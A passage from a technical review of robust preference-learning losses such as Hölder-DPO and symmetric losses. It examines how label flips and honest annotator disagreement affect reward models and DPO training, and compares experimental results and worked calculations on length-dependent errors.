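To cover larger amounts of contamination, Fujisawa and colleagues assume that some parameter setting reproduces the clean distribution exactly, and that near this setting the average of σ(m)^γ over the flipped labels is close to zero. The second assumption is the tail condition of the gamma-divergence, applied to labels. With γ = 2, σ(m)^γ for a flipped label is 0.0003 on a pair separated by 4, 0.03 on a pair separated by 1.5 and 0.14 on a pair separated by 0.5, where even a correct label has a value of only 0.39. The second assumption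 is therefore reasonable for clear pairs and poor for close ones, and random flips affect both kinds of pair.

Fujisawa and colleagues also claim that no earlier variant of DPO is redescending, which is right for most of the variants they examine. As a flipped label becomes more extreme, its gradient weight approaches 1 under ordinary DPO, 1 − c under label smoothing and (1 − c)/(1 − 2c) under the debiased loss. It grows without limit under IPO, a variant that uses squared error.

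The claim is wrong for Dr. DPO, which divides the weight of each flipped label by the average weight over the whole dataset, including the clean labels. With that average, the influence of an extreme flip falls to zero at the same rate as in Hölder-DPO with γ = 1/β′. The proof instead divides by the average weight of the flipped labels alone, so the weights cannot all go to zero.

### At its default setting, Hölder-DPO is a symmetric loss

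The loss that Fujisawa and colleagues train with is simpler than the density power divergence. Let p = σ(m) be the model's probability for the observed label. In their scaling, the density power loss on one comparison is

−(1 + γ)p^γ + γ[p^(1+γ) + (1 − p)^(1+γ)].

The bracket covers both labels that the annotator could have given. Fujisawa and colleagues treat the corresponding integral as intractable and replace it with an average over the observed labels, which leaves

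−(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ).

They call this a coarse approximation and list it as a limitation. For a given pair of answers, however, the exact expression has just one more term, which would take almost no extra computation.

The missing term changes what the model learns. Fujisawa and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from their formula. With γ = 1, the simplified loss is p² − 2p = (1 − p)² − 1, which is the Brier score minus a constant. With γ = 2, the default and the value in nearly all their experiments, it is

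−3p² + 2p³.

The expression for the opposite label has 1 − p in place of p, and the two expressions sum to −1 for every p. The default loss is therefore exactly symmetric, and it tolerates random flips for the same reason the sigmoid loss does. This explanation does not need the tail condition or the redescending property. The exact density power loss at γ = 2 is not symmetric, since it gives the same estimates as the Brier score.

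Other values of γ give the loss a different character. Its gradient weight is γ(1 + γ)σ(m)^γσ(−m)², so on a pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin m, a wrong label pulls e^((2−γ)m) times as hard as a correct one. For γ below 2, the best margin for a group of labels with its own margin is the log-odds of the majority divided by 2 − γ:

| γ | Pull of a wrong label relative to a correct one, margin of 4 | Best margin for a 60% majority |
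|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 7.4 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1 | unlimited |
| 4 | 0.0003 | unlimited |

Only γ = 1 gives the exact log-odds. When γ is above 2, labels that agree with the model produce larger gradients than those that contradict it, so training can reinforce a ranking that is already wrong. With γ = 6 and a 60% majority for the better answer, a margin that starts below −0.10 becomes more negative. In direct preference optimisation, the language model usually starts as a copy of the reference model, so every margin starts at zero and this does not happen at first. A separate reward model usually starts with a randomly initialised output layer, so some of its margins could start negative.

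### Why the size of the margins matters

A reward model that has learned only the majority label can be enough to choose the better of two answers. Training a language model against it also requires scores of the right size, because the optimal language model depends on them. With the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, the optimal probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β), where r is its score and β is the strength of the penalty.

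Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B the same probability, 55% of people prefer A, and β = 1. A calibrated reward model gives A a margin of 0.2 over B, and the optimal language model chooses A over B 55% of the time. If the reward model has instead learned a margin of 4 from the same 55% majority, the language model chooses A 98% of the time. The size of the scores also determines how a language model trades one quality against another. If a trivial difference in style has as large a margin as a serious factual error, training may improve the style but make the answers less accurate.

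The gamma loss, by contrast, produces margins that are too small when it fits the labels freely, because it reproduces the flattened probabilities. If the flip rate e is known, one can correct a fitted probability p′ afterwards with p = (p′ − e)/(1 − 2e). With e = 0.3, a fitted probability of 69.3% becomes 98.2%. This correction is impossible once a symmetric loss has driven every majority to the same large margin, although in practice training stops before margins become infinite.

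### Tests on language models

Fujisawa and colleagues ran their main test on film reviews from IMDb. GPT2-large, an older, fairly small language model, continued the first 20 tokens of each review in four ways, which gave six pairs per review. SiEBERT, a program that rates how positive a text is, supplied the true rewards. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 and trained on 10,000 of them, with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped. SiEBERT then rated what the trained model wrote for 2,000 other prompts.

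Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 had a higher average reward than ordinary DPO, label smoothing, the debiased loss and Dr. DPO at every flip rate. Its reward fell only slightly as the flip rate rose. It also kept improving during training after the other methods had levelled off. With 40% of the labels flipped, the average reward varied with γ as follows:

| γ | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8975 |
| 2 | 0.9420 |
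| 4 | 0.9446 |
| 6 | 0.9561 |
| 8 | 0.9470 |

The loss redescends at all of these values, including γ = 1. The largest improvement comes between γ = 1, where the loss still fits calibrated probabilities, and γ = 2, where it starts to follow the majority label. This suggests that some other property matters more than redescending against random flips, although the evidence comes from one dataset.

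The design of the test also favours Hölder-DPO. It excludes pairs with small reward differences, the close calls on which the tail condition fails. Before the flips, the answer with the higher reward always won, so there was no genuine disagreement for a calibrated model to represent. Such data suits a loss that pushes every majority towards certainty.

Chowdhury and colleagues had used nearly the same design a year earlier, with the same language model, rating program and threshold of 0.1. With 40% of the labels flipped, their debiased loss achieved an average reward of 0.99 throughout training, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO on the flipped labels ended at 0.88. Hölder-DPO's best result, 0.9561, is lower than the debiased loss's 0.99, even though Fujisawa and colleagues found Hölder-DPO better in their own runs. The two teams trained for different lengths of time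 and may have generated text differently, so the scores are not directly comparable, and it remains unclear which method is better when the flip rate is known.

Fujisawa and colleagues also used Golden HH, a version of the HH-RLHF dialogues in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. They flipped up to 40% of the labels in 42,500 training examples and trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2. A version of GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the preferred ones in the dataset. Hölder-DPO won most often with both models, and with Phi-2 it was the only method to win more than half of the comparisons. The preferred and rejected answers in Golden HH are probably easy to tell apart as well, since a model can learn to recognise GPT-4's style.

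The largest models in the study had 8 and 12 billion parameters. Fujisawa and colleagues trained them on OASST1, a collection of 18,000 messages in 35 languages, with 40% of the labels flipped. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the models' answers.

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Debiased loss | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

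Dr. DPO came second with both models, which fits its close mathematical relationship to Hölder-DPO. Hölder-DPO led ordinary DPO by about 5 percentage points, but the published figures include no margins of error.

Nishimori and colleagues tested the sigmoid and ramp losses on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They used 20,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and 20,000 from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the trained model's answers were more helpful than reference answers. For comparison, they also tested the loss from ROPO, a 2024 method that mixes log loss with the sigmoid loss. The table gives win rates averaged over ten rounds of generating answers.

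| Loss | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Debiased loss | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss beat ordinary DPO by 1.3 to 5.2 points in every column. It did so even without added flips, possibly because the original labels already contain errors. Ordinary DPO lost only about 5 points on each dataset when 40% of the labels were flipped at random.

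The results for the debiased loss may be unreliable. Nishimori and colleagues print its formula with a plus sign where Chowdhury and colleagues have a minus, which would turn the loss into a rescaled form of label smoothing. Their formula for label smoothing also swaps its two weights, so both errors may be only misprints. But if the code contains the same sign error, the table does not test the debiased loss.

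Neither team compared its loss with the other's. Comparing Hölder-DPO with the sigmoid loss would be informative because both are symmetric and redescending, and they differ mainly in how strongly they concentrate on close pairs. At a margin of 4, the sigmoid loss keeps 7% of the weight it gives a tie, while Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 keeps 0.5%.

### Tests on separately trained reward models

Hölder-DPO's experiments all train the language model directly. Some of the competing losses have also had tests on separate reward models.

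In their IMDb experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues also trained reward models on the labels with 40% flips and used them to train GPT2-large by reinforcement learning. The average true reward was 0.78 with log loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the debiased loss, compared with 0.99 when the reward model was trained on clean labels. Log loss did worse here than in direct preference optimisation, where it reached 0.88. This is one sign that wrong labels can do more damage when a language model learns from a separate reward model, although the two training procedures also differ in other ways.

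Nishimori and colleagues tested a much simpler reward model, a small image network that scores handwritten digits. The true reward of an image was its digit. They drew labels for 10,000 training pairs from the Bradley–Terry model, then flipped some of them. The table shows how often the trained network scored the larger digit higher in new pairs.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
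|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

The sharp decline under log loss probably reflects memorisation. The network was trained on the same pairs 100 times, enough to learn many individual wrong labels, and log loss gives those labels the most weight. The sigmoid and ramp losses give little or no weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. The unhinged loss is symmetric but not redescending, because it gives every label the same weight, and it did much worse than the other two symmetric losses. Symmetry guarantees the right answer only for the average over all possible flips, so the shape of the loss still matters when the number of labels is limited.

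Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M on reward models for three simulated robots, with three kinds of wrong label. In the first, errors were most common when the two movements being compared were about equally good. In the second, simulated annotators gave too much weight to the last part of each movement, and in the third they made irrational choices. Robots trained with R³M outperformed those trained with log loss on every task and with every kind of error. The first kind is the closest to a plausible pattern of human mistakes, and neither the symmetry argument nor the tail condition gives a full guarantee for it.

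## Telling a wrong label from honest disagreement

After training with a robust loss, one can also look for wrong labels by sorting the comparisons by σ(m), the probability the model gives to each label, and inspecting those with the lowest values. Sorting by gradient weight would not work, because labels that agree strongly with the model also have tiny weights. Any preference model can produce such a ranking, but one trained on log loss may have learned some of the wrong labels and would then rate them as probable. The ranking has no natural cut-off, and an improbable label may not be a mistake.

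### Estimating the share of wrong labels

Kanamori and Fujisawa estimated the clean share, which can serve as a cut-off, by adding a scale parameter c to the model and fitting c · p_θ instead of p_θ. If the contamination meets the tail condition, it drops out of the density power divergence and leaves only the clean part of the data, (1 − ε)p. The best fit is then p_θ = p, with c equal to the clean share, 1 − ε. The gamma-divergence cannot estimate c, because its value stays the same when the model is multiplied by a constant. In one of their examples, 20% of 50 points were outliers, and the estimated share was 19.8%. In a regression with an expected 30% of outliers, the estimated share was 26.5%.

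For preference labels, their formula becomes

c = Σ σ(m_i)^γ / Σ [σ(m_i)^(1+γ) + σ(−m_i)^(1+γ)].

As before, the denominator is the value expected from clean data. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* uses the same scaled model to build a joint synthetic posterior for θ and ε.

This 2026 method, called Hölder–Bayes, still relies on the contamination being separable from the clean data.

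Hölder-DPO changes the formula. As in their training loss, Fujisawa and colleagues keep only the observed label in the denominator. The ratio then always exceeds 1, which would imply a negative share of wrong labels, so they multiply it by the average probability of the observed labels:

1 − ε̂ = (average of σ(m)) · (average of σ(m)^γ) / (average of σ(m)^(1+γ)).

If the model gives every clean label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, this formula returns the exact share of clean labels. The method then flags the N · ε̂ labels with the lowest σ(m), where N is the number of comparisons. It needs no clean validation data or gradients, so running it on large datasets takes little compute.

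### How well the detector finds random flips

In the IMDb test, the estimates were accurate up to a flip rate of 20% and then levelled off. The table shows the results with 40% of the labels flipped. Precision is the share of flagged labels that had been flipped. The last column is the share of all flipped labels that the method found, calculated from the other two columns.

| γ | Estimated share of wrong labels | Precision | Flipped labels found |
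|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 (default) | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

Flagging labels at random would give a precision of 40%, so the ranking is informative. The estimated share is less reliable, since it ranges from 24% to 44% on the same data depending on γ. Fujisawa and colleagues note that γ = 6 would have matched best here, but nobody can choose γ this way when the true rate is unknown. On Golden HH, they report nearly perfect estimates and detection with both models.

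They then applied the method to the original Anthropic HH dataset without adding any flips. With γ = 2 and Phi-2, the estimate was about 25%, the highest of the three datasets they examined. They regard this as consistent with earlier reports of noise in HH. The estimate could be too low, because the method also gave only 24% at this setting for IMDb data with 40% flips. It could also be too high, because the method was tested on data in which every improbable label was a deliberately introduced error.

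### The estimate on data with no errors

The following example is a separate calculation, not one of Fujisawa and colleagues' tests. Suppose that 70% of people prefer one answer in every pair and 30% prefer the other, that every label is honest, and that the model knows these probabilities exactly. Then 70% of the observed labels have a probability of 0.7 and 30% have a probability of 0.3. With γ = 2, the three averages are

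- σ: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58
- σ²: 0.7 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.370
- σ³: 0.7 × 0.343 + 0.3 × 0.027 = 0.2482

The estimated clean share is 0.58 × 0.370 / 0.2482 = 0.865, so the method estimates 13.5% contamination in data that contain no errors. Every label it flags comes from someone in the 30% minority. Deleting those labels would raise the majority's share from 70% to 81% and the best-fitting margin from 0.85 to 1.45.

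Kanamori and Fujisawa's formula correctly estimates zero contamination here, because its numerator and denominator are both 0.370. The false alarm comes from leaving out the label that the annotator did not choose.

Restoring the missing term would not be enough if the model is overconfident. At γ = 2, Hölder-DPO's training loss is symmetric, so it pushes the model towards complete certainty about the majority's choice in a group of similar pairs. Once the model is certain, both formulas count the entire minority as contamination.

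| Honest split | Hölder-DPO's estimate, model knows the split | Either formula, model certain of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 6.2% | 40% |
| 70 to 30 | 13.5% | 30% |
| 80 to 20 | 14.0% | 20% |
| 90 to 10 | 8.8% | 10% |

The estimate for HH may therefore mix mistakes with disagreement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators 63% of the time, about the rate expected if every pair honestly divided people 75 to 25. If the model were certain of each majority preference, the estimated contamination would then be 25% even with no mistakes in the data. But the agreement rate would be the same if every pair had one right answer and each person chose the wrong one a quarter of the time. Neither the agreement rate nor the estimate can therefore be used to tell mistakes from disagreement.

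### Improbable labels are common even when the model is right

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show how many labels can go against the better answer when nobody makes a mistake. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from one language model and formed 300,000 pairs. A reward model with 70 billion parameters scored the answers in place of human judges. The team then labelled the pairs in two ways, first by always choosing the answer with the higher score, and then by drawing each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model with the same scores. With random draws, the lower-scoring answer won in 33.6% of the pairs.

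These labels are all valid because they follow exactly the probabilities that a reward model is supposed to learn. A detector that removed every label against the higher-scoring answer would delete about 100,000 of them. The remaining labels would still show which answer is better but no longer by how much, so a reward model trained on them would learn margins that are too large.

The 33.6% depends on the scale of the large model's scores, and doubling them all would lower it, so it does not measure human disagreement. Both answers in a pair came from the same language model, so many pairs were probably close. Still, a third of the labels can be improbable without being wrong, and the reward models that Aouad and colleagues trained on them kept improving with more data. The improvement followed the same mathematical form as with noiseless labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

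### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* examined why annotators disagree in 2024, using two datasets that record each annotator's judgement. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and on 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and classified the likely causes, often finding more than one per pair. The table shows the most common causes.

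| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

The researchers concluded that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not annotator error. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, since they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a misclick could easily look like a difference in taste. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may have missed.

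The study also tested whether a reward model can recognise pairs on which people disagree. The researchers treated a small margin as a sign of disagreement. On this test, Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance, even when they trained on every annotator's label. Models that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer did better, with the best reaching 0.65. An ordinary reward model may therefore be just as confident about a divided pair as about a unanimous one, which is a serious problem for a list of suspect labels based on margins.

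Later work has questioned whether a forced choice records people's preferences properly. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), participants could mark several answers as acceptable, and doing so was the most common pattern across 321 judgements. If someone who likes both answers has to pick one, neither choice is a mistake.

Some disagreement reflects no stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at 44 cases in which a person rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that in 57% of these cases the person had no real opinion. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

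However, filtering out inconsistent annotators can change the result. In a second dataset, the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. In 18.6% of cases, removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### What a robust method does to a consistent minority

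Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer short answers and 20% always prefer detailed ones. The pooled labels look exactly like those of a group that unanimously prefers short answers but gets 20% of labels wrong, so no method that uses only the pooled labels can tell the two situations apart. In contamination notation, P is the majority's distribution, Q is the minority's and ε is 0.2.

Whether the model keeps the minority's view depends on the method. Under the gamma loss, a model that can fit these pairs separately still learns the 80 to 20 split, but if the pairs share parameters with others, the rest of the data can override the minority. Hölder-DPO at its default setting pushes the model's predicted probability that short answers are better towards 1. Deleting the suspect pairs has the widest effect, because any model later trained on the cleaned data also loses the minority's view.

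Fujisawa and colleagues describe their approach as utilitarian because it takes the majority's opinion as the truth and treats deviating opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic language or following instructions, but potentially harmful when the purpose is to form opinions or deliberate. For those cases, they recommend methods that protect under-represented groups.

The concern is most concrete for safety judgements. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups had identifiable rules for labelling as unsafe some content that the majority labelled safe. A model trained on majority labels would not learn those rules. A detector trained on the pooled labels could flag labels that follow those rules as errors because they differ from the majority's.

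Asking the same person twice would help separate mistakes from minority views. If everyone prefers answer A but 30% of labels flip at random, two labels agree 58% of the time, whether they come from two people or from one person asked twice. If instead 30% of people firmly prefer answer B, two people still agree 58% of the time, but each person always agrees with themselves. Real data probably fall between these cases, since people often but not always repeat their choices. Asking twice cannot identify someone who consistently misunderstands the instructions.

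Most datasets do not allow this check. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, notes that with three annotators per post, a 2–1 split may mean that one person applied a different standard or misread the post. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls on developers to publish each annotator's labels so that researchers can study where disagreement comes from. Researchers could also use these labels to model how reliable each annotator is.

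### Removing the suspects improved the win rate

The main argument for removing suspect pairs is that models seem to perform better without them. When Fujisawa and colleagues deleted the flagged pairs from HH and retrained, every method they tested won more often against the dataset's preferred answers. Ordinary DPO and Dr. DPO on the cleaned data even beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also found that careful curation improved reward models on all the benchmarks it used. In its early experiments, models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant features such as text format.

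Other evidence, however, suggests that dissenting judgements can improve a model, even on a measure most people would endorse. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared several ways of handling disagreement between raters. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, compared with 0.158 for majority vote and 0.039 for keeping only unanimous cases. Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all. The study used ratings rather than paired comparisons, though, and requiring unanimity probably also left less data.

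Fujisawa and colleagues' examples of deleted pairs make the improvement on HH harder to interpret. In one, a user asks how to take an illegal drug, and in another, where to hide a camera among someone's belongings. Both answers in each pair go along with the request, and the annotator preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues call these labels flipped because the other answer is more helpful. But HH covers harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and an annotator trying to limit harm would have had good reason to choose the less informative answer.

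The judge may share the detector's bias. The judge called "GPT-4" in these tests was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. *Diverging Preferences* tested language models as judges on pairs where people disagreed about whether to comply or refuse. The judge favoured the complying answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. If GPT-4.1 nano has a similar tendency, deleting labels that favour caution could raise the win rate even if those labels were right.

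Judges of this kind also don't reveal when people disagree. On MultiPref, the judge in *Diverging Preferences* declared a winner in 74% of divided pairs, about as often as in pairs on which people agreed. A higher win rate is therefore good evidence that the judge prefers the new answers and some evidence that people would too, but it cannot show that the deleted labels were mistakes or that people who disagreed with the majority are no worse off. Fujisawa and colleagues also report no comparison with deleting the same number of pairs at random. A better test would include that comparison, new labels from several people for the deleted pairs, and a measure of how satisfied those who had disagreed with the majority are with the retrained model.

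## Systematic errors that the model can learn

Giving little weight to improbable labels works only if the wrong labels stay improbable. Systematic errors follow a rule, such as favouring the longer answer, and a reward model that learns the rule will give the wrong labels a high probability.

### Flip probabilities that depend on the answers

As before, η_A is the probability that a label for answer B flips to answer A, and η_B is the probability of the reverse. If a share p of careful annotators prefer A, the share of labels that favour A is

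p′ = (1 − η_B) · p + η_A · (1 − p).

Random flips have η_A = η_B = e on every pair. Errors are systematic if η_A or η_B depends on the prompt or the answers.

Some systematic errors are equally likely in both directions on a given pair. For example, annotators may make more mistakes of both kinds on long answers that are hard to read. If the flip rate is below one half, these errors shrink majorities but don't reverse them, whereas errors that favour one side can.

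### A worked example with length

This example is a constructed calculation, not a published experiment. A reward model scores each answer as a times its quality plus b times its length. The true values are a = 2 and b = 0, so length doesn't matter. In every pair, the better answer leads by one unit of quality. It is one unit longer than the other answer in half the pairs and one unit shorter in the other half. The true margin is 2 in both halves, and careful annotators choose the better answer 88.1% of the time.

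Now suppose that 40% of the labels flip in the half where the better answer is shorter, which is 20% of all labels. The better answer's share in that half falls to 0.6 × 88.1% + 0.4 × 11.9% = 57.6%. With plentiful data, log loss fits both shares exactly:

a + b = log(0.881 / 0.119) = 2.00

a − b = log(0.576 / 0.424) = 0.31

The model therefore learns a = 1.15 and b = 0.85. If two answers are equally good but one is a unit longer, it predicts that 70% of people prefer the longer one. A language model trained on these scores could raise its score as much by adding 1.36 units of length as by adding one unit of quality.

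The gamma loss gives the same a and b for every γ, because two parameters let the model set the margin in each half separately, and the gamma loss then always fits the log-odds of the observed labels. A symmetric loss such as the sigmoid loss would follow the majority in each half, so it would still rank the better answer first. But if 50% of the labels for the shorter answer had flipped in the half where it is better, and none had flipped back, the longer answer would have won 56% of the labels there, and the symmetric loss would have pushed the model towards certainty about the wrong answer.

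The tail condition is the premise that fails. Under the true parameters, a label for the longer, worse answer has a probability of 0.12, which is fairly low. Under a = 1.15 and b = 0.85, its probability is 0.42, so these labels no longer look like outliers. Honest annotators who valued quality at 1.15 and length at 0.85 would produce labels in exactly the same proportions, so no loss can recover the true values from these labels alone.

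### When a robust loss still helps

One way to prevent the bias is to use a model that cannot represent it. Without the length term, log loss in the example gives a = 0.99. The model no longer rewards length, but it underestimates the effect of quality by half. The gamma loss again gives the same answer as log loss, because every comparison now has a margin of the same size, so margin size cannot make some comparisons count more than others.

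A robust loss helps when clean comparisons determine the same parameters and the wrong labels fall on pairs with larger margins. Suppose the true values are a = 1 and b = 0. The answers differ by one unit each of quality and length in 900 close pairs, and by four units of each in 100 wide pairs. The better answer is longer in half of each group. The table shows what the model learns when 30% of the labels flip on pairs whose better answer is shorter, either in the wide group or in the close group.

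| Pairs with flipped labels | Log loss | Gamma loss, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide pairs, better answer shorter | quality 0.78, length 0.22 | quality 0.98, length 0.02 |
| Close pairs, better answer shorter | quality 0.77, length 0.23 | quality 0.72, length 0.28 |

In the first case, the gamma loss removes nearly all of the length bias. In the second, it makes the bias worse, because the loss discounts the clean wide pairs that could have corrected it. The second case is probably more realistic, since annotators are likely to rely on length most when quality is hard to judge.

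### Experiments with length-dependent flips

*Learning Where It Matters* compares random label flips with flips that depend on length. It proposes geometric anchor preference optimisation (GAPO), which tests how fragile each comparison's margin is. For each batch, GAPO shifts the language model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall furthest.

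The experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on the Anthropic HH dialogues. The length-dependent flips created a bias towards shorter answers. The table shows how often each model's implicit reward ranked test pairs correctly.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
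| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% | 62.8% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

With 20% random flips, DPO loses less than half a point and Dr. DPO loses 2 points. With the same number of length-dependent flips, DPO loses 9 points and Dr. DPO loses 17, which makes Dr. DPO slightly worse than guessing. If the preferred answer is longer in about half of the pairs, flipping 20% of all labels reverses 40% of the labels in that half, as in the worked example. Flipping 40% of all labels reverses 80% of the labels in that half, so most of them are wrong.

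Dr. DPO gives more weight to labels that are already probable under the model. Once the model had learned that shorter answers tend to win, many of the flipped labels would have been probable too. This may explain why Dr. DPO performed worse than DPO, though the study did not test this.

None of the three methods uses a gamma loss. DPO uses log loss, Dr. DPO lacks the gamma-divergence's normalising term, and GAPO weights pairs by fragility instead of probability. Dr. DPO is the most similar, so its result is a reason for caution about the gamma loss, but not direct evidence about it.

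GAPO's lead is also hard to interpret. Its implicit reward averages log-probabilities over tokens, whereas DPO's sums them, so GAPO may handle length differently for reasons unrelated to its weights. The weights separate good labels from bad only moderately. In a separate check with 20% random flips, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth had been flipped, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. DPO scores lower with 10% length-dependent flips than with 20%, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

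*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* simulated a similar problem by concentrating label flips on pairs with high values of a feature unrelated to the true preference. When 40% of the labels were flipped this way, none of the methods tested recovered the direction of the true preference.

Even random label flips can make a reward model's scores depend more on answer length. In models trained on HH-RLHF, Wu measured a correlation between length and score of 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them flipped at random. Labels flipped at that rate carry almost no information, so the tendency to score answers by length probably came from the network itself.

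### Why shifted ratings did little harm

A study of graded preferences seems at first to give the opposite result. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained separate reward models on HelpSteer2, whose annotators rate preferences on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3, with 0 for a tie. Their model divides the range of possible score differences into one interval for each rating and learns the boundaries together with the scores.

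The training ratings were corrupted in two ways. A "systematic shift" moved a rating one level up or down with equal probability, and random noise replaced it with any of the seven ratings. The table shows the average accuracy on RewardBench, which consists of pairs of answers in which the better one is known. With uncorrupted ratings, the accuracy was 84.3%.

| Share of ratings corrupted | Shifted by one level | Replaced at random |
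|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Shifting every rating did no measurable harm, and Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the learned boundaries absorb systematic biases. But these shifts don't depend on the answers, so they are not systematic errors in the sense used here. They also never reverse a preference, because a slight preference of +1 becomes either a tie (0) or a stronger preference (+2). Upward and downward shifts are equally common, so they largely cancel out.

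If the labels shifted one level towards the longer answer, every tie would become a slight preference for the longer answer, and every slight preference for the shorter answer would become a tie. The boundaries between levels are the same for all pairs, so they could not account for an error that depends on which answer is longer, but the model could fit the error by giving longer answers higher scores.

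### Annotators who share an error

Independent mistakes partly cancel out because they pull the parameters in different directions. The combined pull of n independent mistakes grows roughly with the square root of n, while the pull of n mistakes that follow the same rule grows in proportion to n. So 400 wrong labels from one rule pull about 20 times as hard as 400 unrelated ones.

Wrong labels may follow a shared rule, either because one annotator labelled a large part of the dataset or because everyone followed the same guideline. These labels are consistent with each other, so they behave like labels from a second population with its own reward. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a biased labeller by adding a fixed random direction to the true reward weights, with the size of the addition set by μ. As μ grows, more of the labels contradict the true preferences, but they all follow from the same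 biased reward.

Suppose that 30% of the labels in the worked example come from annotators who were told to prefer thorough answers but judge by length alone, with a margin of 3 in favour of the longer answer, and the other 70% come from careful annotators. Log loss and the gamma loss both give a = 1.38 and b = 0.84. A flexible reward model therefore fits the mixture of the two groups instead of fitting one and rejecting the other as outliers. The length term is almost the same as in the first version of the example, where the errors had quite a different cause.

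*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes a similar argument about annotators who share stressful working conditions. It predicts that a reward model will learn the shift in their judgements by giving certain wording higher scores, and that training a language model on those scores will make the shift more visible.

### Estimating flip probabilities from features

Correcting a bias that the model can express requires information from outside the pooled labels, or an assumption that takes its place. FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assumes that the probability of a flip follows a simple formula. If p is the model's probability for the observed label before any flip, the probability of observing it is

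(1 − ε_x) · p + ε_x · (1 − p), where ε_x = σ(ω · h(x) + ω₀).

Here h(x) is a list of features of the pair, and ω and ω₀ are learned parameters. The features include the average length of the two answers, how much their lengths differ, and similar measures based on the language model's probabilities and implicit rewards. Training alternates between updating the flip model and updating the language model on the negative logarithm of this probability.

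This changes the balance between right and wrong labels, which the gamma loss cannot do. In the worked example, suppose FA-DPO is given the true value ε_x = 0.4 for the half where the better answer is shorter. At the true margin of 2, a label for the worse answer has a gradient weight of 0.88 under log loss and 0.05 under FA-DPO. A label for the better answer has weights of 0.12 and 0.04. FA-DPO therefore reduces the ratio of the wrong label's weight to the right label's from 7.4 to 1.36, which is exactly the ratio needed to make the true margin the best fit.

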